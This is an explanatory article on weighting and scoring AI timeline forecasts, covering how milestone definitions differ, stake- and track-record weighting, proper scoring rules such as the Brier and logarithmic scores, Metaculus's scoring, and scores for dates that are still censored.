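# Scoring rules and stake-weighting for AI timeline forecasts

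## What has to be weighted: AI timeline forecasts and three ways to weigh them

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence (AI) will first reach a stated milestone, such as writing software without human engineers or matching top experts at almost every mental task. These forecasts come from surveys of researchers, forecasting websites, markets where traders bet on related questions, and models published by research groups. They differ by decades. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) judged it likely that AI able to replace every human researcher at an AI company would arrive in 2027. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely AI that can do most of what people do with their minds) was 2050, assuming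 it arrives before 2100.

A reader who wants to combine these forecasts into one probability has to decide how much each should count. One approach gives more weight to people whose past forecasts did well under scoring rules, which are formulas that grade a stated probability once the outcome is known. Another, stake-weighting, gives more weight to people who stand to lose more by being wrong. Both approaches need forecasts about the same event, but AI timeline forecasts are often about different events.

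### A forecast is a spread of dates

A full timeline forecast is a probability distribution, which records a person's beliefs better than a single date does. It gives, for every future date, the chance that the milestone will have arrived by then. The median is the date at which that chance reaches 50%, and the quartiles are the dates at which it reaches 25% and 75%.

Suppose two forecasters, writing at the start of 2027, both name the start of 2037 as their median. One family of curves covers both of them. The probability that the milestone arrives within *t* years is

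P(t) = 1 − 2^(−(t/10)^k)

and every value of *k* gives 50% at ten years. With *k* = 1, the chance of arrival in any year, given that the milestone has not come yet, stays fixed at 6.7%. With *k* = 3 that chance starts close to zero and climbs steeply, which suits somebody who thinks that several known obstacles must fall first.

| Arrival within | Steady yearly chance (k = 1) | Rising yearly chance (k = 3) |
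|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 19% | 2% |
| 5 years | 29% | 8% |
| 10 years | 50% | 50% |
| 20 years | 75% | 99.6% |

Two forecasters with the same median would give a government deciding what to have ready by 2030 risk estimates that differ by a factor of ten. The first forecaster's estimate is the higher one for 2030 but the lower one for twenty years out, when it still leaves a quarter of the probability for later dates.

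The same thing happens with real forecasts. Metaculus, a website where members post probabilities and earn points for accuracy, has long asked about the first "weakly general AI". An older copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, from when 1,516 people had answered, shows a median of 12 November 2027 and quartiles of December 2025 and June 2032. In October 2026 the median was 3 September 2027, only ten weeks earlier, but the quartiles had narrowed to September 2026 and November 2029. The range containing the middle half of the crowd's probability had shrunk from six and a half years to about three, which the medians alone don't show. The lower quartile had also already passed. Perhaps many members had not updated their forecasts, or perhaps they thought that a qualifying system might already exist and only lack a ruling.

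A forecast's headline date may be its most likely year rather than its median. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story of superhuman AI arriving in 2027. They later added a note clarifying that 2027 was their single most likely year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. This gap is expected when a distribution has a long tail of late dates.

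Some published medians also leave out the possibility that the event never comes. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and named 2050 on the assumption that it does arrive by then. Their chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and their true fifty-fifty date is later than the year in the headline. (The sum is approximate, because medians across a panel do not multiply exactly.)

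### The milestones are different events

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast an "Automated Coder", meaning AI so good at programming that the leading AI company, if it had to choose, would let its human programmers go rather than stop coding with AI. This definition depends on what one company would choose, and no public test settles that. By November the same group, the AI Futures Project, had turned to two further milestones. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" is defined in the same way, but for a company's research staff. A "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

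Metaculus defines weakly general AI by a set of tests. An early version of the question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, required one unified system to pass a Turing test (holding a typed conversation that judges take for a person's), score at least 90% on a set of puzzles about what pronouns refer to, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play. The system had to have seen fewer than ten of the entrance exams in training. In a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing would decide by majority vote. An AI could meet these criteria without displacing any engineers, while one that had displaced thousands might fail because its training data included too many old exams.

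The Forecasting Research Institute used a much stricter definition of AGI. The system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. It must also be on sale at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. The panelists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, rather than when it would arrive. A footnote to the same post gives the standard as "top human performance", so even a careful reader could think the post defines two different events.

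The wording of a question alone can move a forecast by half a century. In October 2023 Korzekwa and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The respondents gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans in every possible task by 2047, but their 50% date for all occupations becoming fully automatable was 2116. Taken literally, the second date should be no later than the first, because an occupation is made of tasks and machines that beat people at every task could also do every job. In the next round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024, the two dates were 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Averaging them would give 2070, which is not a forecast of either event. The report also says the researchers behind the survey could not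 fully explain the gap. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys.

Forecasts of when AI will be able to do a job also differ from forecasts of when it will be used to do it. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He separately forecasts how long AI will take to actually do even half of those jobs, and gives only a 50% chance that the delay is under ten years.

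### Matching forecasts before combining them

Forecasts have to refer to one event and one deadline before anybody can average them. The following steps are enough for most cases.

1. Copy out the milestone in the forecaster's own words, together with whatever settles it: a test, a vote, a company's decision.
2. Note the day of the forecast and any condition on it.
3. Choose one deadline and read off each forecaster's probability of arrival by then. If only a few points are public, interpolate. A straight line between Alexander's first two points gives about 36% by 2030.
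4. Convert conditional forecasts into unconditional ones, or put every forecast on the same condition.
5. Keep forecasts of other milestones out of the average, and use them only as upper or lower limits.

The date of a forecast matters because forecasters change their minds quickly. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI Futures forecaster with the shortest timelines, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, all of the group's forecasters thought 2027 was likely, mainly because of a report on the pace of progress inside the AI company Anthropic. A survey from the spring and a blog post from November differ partly because new evidence came out between them.

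A forecast's conditions are easier to miss. The AI Futures Project admitted in August that it had not made clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and that some of its forecasters had assumed governments would not. Its forecasts since then have described what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. On that condition, Brendan Halstead gave an Automated Coder a 60% chance by January 2030. A reader who thinks a deliberate slowdown is 25% likely, and who would give the milestone a 30% chance in that case, should use an overall probability of 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 30%, or 52.5%.

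The last step works because reaching some milestones implies reaching others. An AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks could also do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, so a coherent forecaster can't give the first a higher probability than the second by the same date. The AI Futures forecasters put Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%, assuming no slowdown. Under that assumption, they must give Alexander's AGI at least 35% by then, while Alexander himself gives it 25%. Their milestone and the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI can't be ordered this way, because a system that never left the laboratory, or that cost ten times a human salary, would meet one definition but not the other.

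Matching also shows where people really disagree. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that "different people are talking about different things". On one milestone, though, his forecast can be compared directly with the AI Futures Project's, and the gap is small even though the two can sound much further apart. He puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

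### What a forecaster can lose

A stake is whatever a forecaster loses by being wrong. On Kalshi and Polymarket, the two large public prediction markets, the stake is real money. Traders buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, and the price serves as a rough probability of that event. Little of that money is bet on AI timelines. An essay in the magazine Asterisk (2026) counted dozens of AI markets, with about $25 million in trading, on which laboratory would have the top model on a given date. Its author, who has built prediction markets himself, thought these markets were not good enough to help anyone make a decision.

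Manifold users bet with play money. If they bet badly, they lose points and standing on the site but no cash. They can also write their own questions, so any milestone can have a market.

Metaculus members stake their reputation rather than money, building up points and a public track record. How much they risk depends on whether anyone can connect the forecast to a person. Early versions of the site let visitors without an account record predictions anonymously, so those visitors risked nothing. Forecasters who publish under their own names risk more, especially if they later grade themselves, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead did when they estimated that AI was advancing at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*.

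### Equal weights, stakes or past scores

The simplest way to combine forecasts for the same milestone and date is a linear pool, or weighted average. Each probability is multiplied by a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the sum is the combined forecast. If three people give probabilities of 40%, 10% and 4%, equal weights yield 18%. If they have staked $500, $100 and $400, weights in proportion to the money yield 22.6%. If their weights are instead based on past scores and come to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the result is 13%. The combined forecast always falls between 4% and 40%, whatever the weights, so weighting cannot correct an error that all three people share.

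The case for equal weights is that errors in opposite directions cancel, and that nobody has to estimate each forecaster's skill, which they could get wrong. The result still depends on who is in the group. The three AI Futures forecasters from August each chose their own settings for the same model, so treating their forecasts as independent counts much of that model three times.

The argument for stakes is that people who lose money when they are wrong have a reason to research more carefully, and to stay out when they know nothing. Asterisk recounts that the economist Robin Hanson built on this idea in 2000 when he proposed "futarchy", a system in which betting markets would evaluate whether policies deliver what they promise. A market weights forecasts automatically, because traders who bet more money move the price further. Applying the idea to named individuals takes an extra step,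 because bet size reflects wealth and appetite for risk as well as knowledge.

The case for weighting forecasters by past scores is that people who have been accurate before are more likely to be accurate again. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, with Peter Scoblic, argued that forecasting tournaments, in which many people answer the same questions and the organisers grade them, can produce useful knowledge for policy. Tournament records can supply the weights, provided that the forecasters' skill carries over to the question at hand.

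The last two methods are especially hard to apply to AI timelines because each milestone arrives at most once and may be decades away. We can check a weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days by counting how many were wet. But someone who gives AGI a 20% chance by 2030 faces a single outcome, and neither result would show that 20% was wrong. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) is scheduled for resolution, meaning a final ruling, on 1 January 2200. A bet on a late date may tie up money for decades, and its owner may value the money quite differently after the milestone arrives.

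Any past score in use today must therefore come from other questions that resolve sooner, and the choice of questions can change which forecasters look best. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts, and his own, with 18 months of AI progress. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who are selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Superforecasters have the best record on geopolitical events, so weights based on geopolitical questions would have favoured one of the groups that did worst on AI. Eighteen months is a short test, however, and forecasters who did well on near-term progress may still be wrong about AGI.

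## Scoring a probability: the Brier score and its rivals

Weighting forecasters by past accuracy requires a way to score them, and some scoring methods give forecasters a reason to misstate their beliefs. Brier (1950), of the US Weather Bureau, described this problem in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Forecasters often found it easier to work out how a forecast would affect their score than to analyse the weather, and might start "playing the system". Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not expect to improve by misstating their probabilities.

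Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether an AI system will pass a certain exam before 2028. The forecaster reports a probability *p*. The outcome *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the squared difference:

B = (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecaster who was certain gets 0 if right and 1 if wrong, and one who said 50% gets 0.25 either way.

### Why honest reports do best

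A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report exactly what they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The proof that the Brier score is strictly proper takes one line of algebra. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *q* and reports *p*. She expects a penalty of (1 − p)² with probability *q* and of p² otherwise, which comes to

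q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Her report doesn't affect the last term. The term before it is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so an honest report gives the lowest expected penalty.

The formula also gives the increase in expected penalty from a dishonest report, which can be very small. Somebody who believes 10% and says 2% adds only 0.08², or 0.0064. A public figure with a reputation for scepticism about AI might happily accept that.

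The absolute error, |p − y|, isn't proper, though it looks as reasonable as the squared error. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports it has an expected error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42. If she reports 100% instead, it falls to 0.30. Under the Brier score, the same exaggeration would raise her expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.30. The expected absolute error is linear in *p*, so the best report is always 0% or 100%. Under this rule, everyone who thought AGI by 2030 less likely than not would do best to report 0%, and a reader couldn't tell a belief of 2% from one of 45%.

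Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* makes the same point with a die. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability he gave to whatever happened, which is one minus the absolute error. If he is asked whether a fair die will show a six, an honest forecast of 17% scores 0.72 on average, while a forecast of 5% scores 0.80. In a laboratory experiment, Nelson and Bessler (1989), in *Subjective Probabilities and Scoring Rules*, found that subjects who forecast over many periods learned to exploit such rules, as the theory predicts, but that inexperienced ones could miss the best strategy at first.

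A proper scoring rule encourages honest reports only from forecasters who care about their expected score. Many tournaments give prizes or status only to those at the top of the ranking, and *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) shows how this changes the best report. Suppose one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance, her rival believes it has a 90% chance, and only the better score wins. If both report honestly, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports more than 90% while her rival stays honest, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance. The winner of a 2017 contest to forecast college basketball games told the organisers that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.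 A leaderboard for AI questions could create the same incentive, so a bold forecast from someone trying to finish first may overstate what that person believes.

### The logarithmic and spherical scores

The other two common rules are easiest to write in terms of *r*, the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. This is p if the event happened and 1 − p if it didn't.

| Rule | Formula | Certain and right | Said 50% | Certain and wrong |
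|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier (lower is better) | (1 − r)² | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Logarithmic (higher is better) | ln r | 0 | −0.69 | minus infinity |
| Spherical (higher is better) | r / √(r² + (1 − r)²) | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |

Whether a higher or lower score is better depends on the scoring rule and on the author. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, put a minus sign in front of the logarithm so that a lower score is better throughout.

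*Rational Decisions* (Good 1992), a lecture first given in 1951, suggested a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates, and later statisticians credit Good with the logarithmic score. A forecaster who believes an event has probability *q* and reports *p* expects a logarithmic score of *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). The slope of this expression with respect to *p* is *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is zero only at *p* = *q*, where the expected score is highest.

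The spherical score, which comes from psychology, has a geometric proof that forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe. The forecast is represented by an arrow from the origin to (p, 1 − p), and the belief by an arrow from the origin to (q, 1 − q). The expected score is the length of the belief arrow times the cosine of the angle between the two. This is largest when the arrows point the same way, and since both end on the line where the coordinates add up to 1, they are then the same arrow.

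There are infinitely many other strictly proper rules. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give a rigorous version of a result by the statistician Leonard Savage that describes them all, apart from some technical exceptions. Any curve that bends upwards everywhere between probabilities 0 and 1 defines a rule. When a forecaster reports *p*, the score is read from the tangent to the curve at *p*. It is the tangent's height at 1 if the event happens and its height at 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is *q* therefore expects a score equal to the tangent's height at *q*. The curve lies above each tangent except where they touch, so reporting *q* gives the highest expected score. The curve −p(1 − p) produces the Brier score with its sign reversed, and p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) produces the logarithmic score.

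### Two scales for one Brier score

Brier's own formula squares the error on each possible answer and adds up the squares, so it covers questions with any number of answers. On a yes-or-no question, the errors on "yes" and "no" are the same size, so the sum is twice (p − y)² and runs from 0 to 2. Many later authors count only one of the two errors, which gives a scale from 0 to 1.

In Brier's worked example, ten forecasts of rain scored 0.19 on the longer scale, which is 0.095 on the shorter one. *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2018) notes that a strictly proper rule stays strictly proper when it is multiplied by a positive number or a constant is added, so both scales reward honest forecasts. Comparing studies that use different scales can mislead, however. A forecasting team that reports 0.30 on the longer scale has done better than one that reports 0.20 on the shorter,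 because 0.30 on the longer scale is 0.15 on the shorter. When a study doesn't state its scale, the quickest way to identify it is to check the score for a 50% forecast, which is 0.25 on the shorter scale and 0.5 on the longer. Every Brier score below is on the 0-to-1 scale unless otherwise noted.

### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

An average Brier score combines separate qualities of a forecaster with the difficulty of the questions. To pull them apart, sort the questions into groups by the probability the forecaster gave, and find the share of each group that happened. Then

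average Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

When questions are grouped by the probability the forecaster gave them, the calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the share for all questions, or base rate, and measures how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where *b* is the base rate, and depends only on the questions.

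Suppose someone has answered 100 questions, 40 of which came out yes.

| Stated probability | Questions | Happened | Share | (Stated − share)² | (Share − 40%)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 8 | 20% | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 40% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Average over all questions | | | | 0.020 | 0.032 |

Uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24, so the average score is 0.020 − 0.032 + 0.24 = 0.228. This forecaster was overconfident in both directions. If a reader treated every "10%" as 20% and every "80%" as 60%, the calibration error would vanish and the score would improve to 0.208. (The sum is exact only if all forecasts within a group are identical. Lumping 8% and 12% together leaves a small remainder.)

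Perfect calibration doesn't guarantee a good score. A forecaster who said 40% a hundred times would have been perfectly calibrated on these questions but would have scored 0.24, worse than the overconfident forecaster in the table. Brier made a similar observation in 1950, adding that forecasts near 0% and 100% are the most useful. Such forecasts are also hard to get right. In his series of 85 rain forecasts, it rained no more than half the time when the forecaster had given a probability of 80% or more.

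Waghmare and Ziegel give a version of this split that works for every proper score, with other measures of distance in place of the squared gaps.

### When an unlikely event happens

Suppose two forecasters gave 2% and 10% to some AI milestone arriving by a certain date, and it did arrive. Their Brier scores are 0.98² = 0.96 and 0.90² = 0.81, which are both very poor and only modestly different. Their logarithmic scores are −3.91 and −2.30, which differ by 1.61, the natural logarithm of 5, because the second forecaster gave the event five times the probability that the first did. On the evidence of this event alone, a reader who had trusted the two equally should now trust the second five times as much as the first.

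The choice of rule can decide which of them has the better record. Add one ordinary question, which also came out yes.

| | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AI milestone | 2% | 10% |
| Ordinary question | 70% | 50% |
| Total Brier score (lower is better) | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| Total logarithmic score (higher is better) | −4.27 | −3.00 |

One slightly better answer on an ordinary question is enough to make up for the miss on AI under the Brier score, but it would take five such answers under the logarithmic score. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of rule has to suit the purpose.

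The two rules agree much more closely over many similar long shots. If the same two forecasters keep giving 2% and 10% to new milestones and none of them arrives, the one giving 2% catches up after 16 questions under the Brier score and 19 under the logarithmic score. The most important factor is therefore whether long shots and ordinary questions are averaged together, as they are in most forecasters' records.

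A theorem by the statistician Mark Schervish, which Gneiting and Raftery restate, shows what the difference between the Brier and logarithmic scores means in practice. Suppose a government will prepare for a milestone if its probability exceeds some threshold *c*. The government loses *c* if it prepares and the milestone doesn't happen, and 1 − *c* if it doesn't prepare and the milestone does happen. Adding up the losses a forecast would cause at every threshold gives the Brier score (after rescaling) if all thresholds count equally, and the logarithmic score with its sign reversed if each threshold is weighted by 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)). A threshold of 1% therefore gets about 25 times as much weight as a threshold of 50% in the logarithmic score, but the same weight in the Brier score. Forecasts of 2% and 10% lead to different decisions only when the threshold lies between them, so the logarithmic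 score suits a reader who would act on a small chance of a very large event, which is a common position on AI.

Metaculus chose the logarithmic score for much the same reason. One of the site's main aims is to forecast consequential events with probabilities under 10% or over 90%, where that score is more sensitive. The logarithmic score is also the only proper rule that, on questions with three or more answers, depends only on the probability given to the correct answer. Suppose two people both gave 40% to the company that first reached a milestone. One split the other 60% evenly between two rivals, and the other put it all on one of them. Their logarithmic scores are equal, but on Brier's original scale they get 0.54 and 0.72. It is debatable whether the second person deserves a worse score for putting the whole 60% on one rival.

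The case for the Brier score is that no single question can ruin a forecaster's record. Someone who gives 0% to an event that happens gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity, and their average stays there however well they do later. Metaculus avoids this by only accepting probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9% on yes-or-no questions. The penalties are still steep within those limits. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if right and loses 2.3 if wrong.

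Some of those penalties will fall on people who made no real mistake about the world. AI questions often end in a contested ruling, and a panel may decide that a system passed on a technicality. A forecaster who had given this a 0.1% chance would lose as much as from ten answers of 50% under the logarithmic score, but only as much as from four under the Brier score. Careful forecasters can allow for odd rulings by never going near 0%. But readers comparing people's insight into AI may not want one disputed ruling to decide the comparison, so they can compute both scores and look closely at any question that reverses the ranking. The spherical score is also bounded, and gives the two forecasters of the AI milestone 0.02 and 0.11. Like the Brier score, it limits the effect of one disputed ruling but responds weakly to differences between small probabilities.

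### Scores relative to a baseline or a crowd

Raw average scores are misleading when forecasters have answered different questions. Suppose Ann is asked twenty times whether AGI will arrive within the coming month. She says 1% every time, nothing happens, and her Brier score is 0.0001. Ben forecasts which of two companies will have the higher-scoring model at the end of each month, and averages 0.20. Ann's score looks two thousand times better, but anybody could have given her answers, while Ben beat the 0.25 he would have got by always saying 50%. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only for exactly the same set of situations.

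Meteorologists deal with this by computing skill scores, which measure improvement over a reference forecast. For the Brier score, skill is 1 minus the forecaster's score divided by the reference's score. In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions, so forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42 on the longer scale. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, so their skill was about 55%. This reference is demanding, since nobody could have known the base rate for those ten occasions in advance. Skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that, for the Brier skill score, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

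Metaculus has used two relative scores since November 2023, both of them built on the logarithmic score. The Baseline score compares a forecast with a flat guess, which on a yes-or-no question means 50%:

Baseline = 100 × (1 + log₂ r)

On Metaculus's Baseline score, a forecast of 50% scores 0, and a certain and correct one would score 100. Someone who says 80% gets +68 if right and −132 if wrong. When the AI milestone arrives, the forecasters who gave it 2% and 10% get −464 and −232. The score isn't adjusted for how easy a question is, so Ann would get +99 on each of her easy questions. Metaculus concedes that a flat 50% guess is easy to beat, and meant the score for members who like to answer as many questions as they can.

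The Peer score adjusts for how difficult a question is. It subtracts the other forecasters' average logarithmic score on the same question from the forecaster's own, then multiplies the result by 100. If everyone gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving next month, everyone gets 0.

| Forecast for an event that happened | Logarithmic score | Peer score |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −3.91 | −230 |
| 10% | −2.30 | +11 |
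| 40% | −0.92 | +219 |

Peer scores on a question always add up to zero. The forecaster who gave the event only a 10% chance still comes out slightly ahead, because the other two did worse on average.

An earlier version, the Relative score, compared each forecast with the median of the crowd. On a question that came out yes, a forecast of 80% against a median of 40% scored ln(80/40), or 0.69. The crowd median is hard to beat, so most members had negative scores. Many found this demoralising, and Metaculus replaced the Relative score.

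Both current scores also average over the whole time a question was due to stay open, with 0 for any period before the forecaster's first answer. Suppose a question asks whether something will happen within four years, and it happens after one. A forecaster who said 80% from the first day earns +68 for that year and 0 for the other three, for a Baseline score of +17. The zeros for those three years prevent members from gaming the question, though the score seems low to someone who was right. Without the zeros, members would do best to start near 100% and come down later, because the question can only end early with a yes.

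A Peer score still depends on which questions a forecaster answers and, just as much, on who else answers them. The Alignment Forum's page *Scoring Rules* notes that scoring against the community's average encourages people to answer only where they think they know more than the community. If the forecaster who said 2% had not taken part, the same 10% forecast would have earned −139 instead of +11. A safer way to compare two people is to keep only the questions that both answered at about the same time and subtract one's logarithmic score from the other's on each.

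## Scoring a date that has not arrived

Every score described so far needs an outcome, and most AI timeline forecasts don't have one yet. But a forecast about a distant milestone also covers the years in between. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance by 2037 also gives it some smaller chance by the end of 2027. If 2027 ends without AGI, that part of the forecast can already be scored.

Statisticians have dealt with this problem for decades in survival analysis, the study of how long things take to happen. Medical studies often end while many of the patients are still alive, so statisticians know only that those patients had not died by a certain date. They call these cases censored, and an AI milestone that hasn't arrived is censored in the same way.

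### The continuous ranked probability score

Once a milestone has arrived, a common score for a date forecast is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Let F(s) be the probability that the forecaster gave to arrival by date *s*, and let *t* be the date on which the milestone arrived. Then

CRPS = ∫ F(s)² ds, from the start to t, + ∫ (1 − F(s))² ds, from t onwards

This is the Brier score for the question "has it arrived by *s*?", added up over every date *s*. Before the arrival date *t*, the right answer is no and the penalty is F(s)². From *t* onward, the right answer is yes and the penalty is (1 − F(s))². The score is in years, and lower is better. A forecaster who is certain of a single date scores the number of years by which that date was wrong.

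The two forecasters from the first section, who both had a median ten years away, show how the score behaves. The table also gives each forecaster's density, the probability per year they had placed at the date of arrival.

| Milestone arrives after | CRPS, steady yearly chance | CRPS, rising yearly chance | Density, steady | Density, rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.6% | 1.8% |
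| 10 years | 2.8 | 0.9 | 3.5% | 10.4% |
| 20 years | 5.6 | 7.8 | 1.7% | 0.3% |

If the milestone arrives after three years, the CRPS gives the two forecasters nearly the same score, although the first placed three times as much probability around that date. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the density each forecaster assigned to the date, so it gives the first forecaster a higher score.

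The CRPS also cannot be computed until the event happens. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that stops at a cut-off date fixed in advance. If the event has not happened by then, the penalty is the sum of F(s)² up to the cut-off. This version is proper, but it ignores the forecast for later dates. With a 2030 cut-off, two people who agree up to 2030 get the same score even if one expects the milestone in 2031 and the other in 2100.

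### The log score for a censored date

The logarithmic score has a censored version too, and it is simpler. With a cut-off date *c*, the forecaster gets

- ln f(t), the logarithm of the density at the date of arrival, if the milestone arrived at *t*, before the cut-off;
- ln(1 − F(c)), the logarithm of the probability given to "not yet", if it didn't.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) proves that a score of this kind is strictly proper, and criticizes researchers for using other popular measures without checking whether they were too. Several of those measures reward dishonest forecasts.

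One of them, the Survival-CRPS, is the same as the version with a cut-off except that, when the event arrives in time, the second sum runs to infinity instead of stopping at the cut-off. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample showing that this score is improper. With a fixed cut-off, placing probability far beyond it rather than just after it raises the forecaster's penalty if the milestone arrives early, and doesn't lower the penalty if the milestone hasn't arrived by then. For the forecaster with the steady yearly chance and a ten-year cut-off, an honest report has an expected penalty of 2.7 years. If she claims instead that whatever hasn't happened within ten years will happen the day after, her expected penalty drops to 1.8 years.

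Zobolas and colleagues showed that the survival version of the Brier score, which checks the forecast at a single date, can favour forecasts that are too early when some events never happen and some cases never reach a recorded cut-off. Suppose a milestone has a 40% chance of arriving by a deadline, a 40% chance of arriving later and a 20% chance of never arriving. If a website averages scores only over questions that eventually resolve, the "never" cases drop out, and the forecast that scores best for the deadline is 40/80, or 50%. The censored log score can fail in the same circumstances, for forecasts that give "never" too little probability. The remedy is to fix a date in advance and score everybody on that date, including on questions where the event has not happened.

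The proofs also assume that the reason for stopping is unrelated to when the event will happen. A website that closed a question because some AI system looked close to qualifying would break this assumption. All of these guarantees also concern averages, and an AI milestone provides only one case, while Zobolas and colleagues recommend a test set of at least 50 to 100. The concordance index, which *Position* (2025) urges survival researchers to stop pursuing, can't be used either, because it measures how often the case with the earlier predicted date comes first, and that requires at least two cases.

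### What a quiet year is worth

Suppose forecaster A gives a milestone a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and forecaster B gives it 10%. A reader trusts them equally, so they start with equal weights. When the deadline passes, the reader can multiply each forecaster's weight by the probability that forecaster gave to what happened, then rescale the weights to add up to 1.

| | Weight on A | Weight on B |
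|---|---|---|
| Before the deadline | 50% | 50% |
| Milestone has not arrived | 36% | 64% |
| Milestone has arrived | 83% | 17% |

If the milestone does not arrive, the odds move in B's favour by a factor of only 1.8, because B gave that outcome 90% and A gave it 50%. If it arrives, they move in A's favour by a factor of 5. This is fair to B because the larger move is less likely, with the reader's combined forecast giving arrival a 30% chance. A's weight falls to 36% if the milestone does not arrive and rises to 83% if it does, so its expected value is 0.7 × 36% + 0.3 × 83% = 50%, which is where it started.

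The last row uses only the fact that the milestone arrived in time. If the reader also uses the date, it matters how each forecaster spread their probability over the possible dates. Suppose A had spread the 50% evenly over the months of 2027, while B had put the whole 10% in December. Arrival in December would then favour B, who had given that month 10%, compared with about 4% from A.

Forecasters with long tails lose even less when a year passes without the milestone. A forecaster who gives a steady 6.7% chance per year assigns a 93% chance to a first year without it, while a sceptic who gives 1% per year assigns 99%. If a reader starts with equal weights on the two, one such year moves the weights to 48.5% for the forecaster and 51.5% for the sceptic. Ten such years move them to 36% and 64%, which is as far as A's single missed deadline moved them. It would therefore take a long time to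 discredit a forecaster with a median in the 2040s by pointing out that nothing has happened yet.

Once a narrow forecast's main window has passed, further years without the milestone lower its score much more than a broad forecast's. The two forecasters with the same ten-year median are level if the milestone has not arrived after ten years, since both gave that outcome 50%. If it has still not arrived after twenty, the forecaster with the steady chance had given "not yet" 25% and the narrow forecaster had given it 0.4%, so the odds are 64 to 1 in favor of the steady forecaster.

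Forecasters often revise their dates before enough years have passed without AGI to count much against them. The log score can account for these revisions if, each year, the reader scores the chance the forecaster currently gives to arrival within the next twelve months, then adds up the scores. A forecaster who always gives AGI an even chance of arriving within two years, with the same chance in each, is giving it 29% for the coming year. After five years without AGI, the probabilities this forecaster gave to "not yet" multiply to 18%. The total score is the same as if the forecaster had announced an 82% chance of arrival within five years at the start and never changed it.

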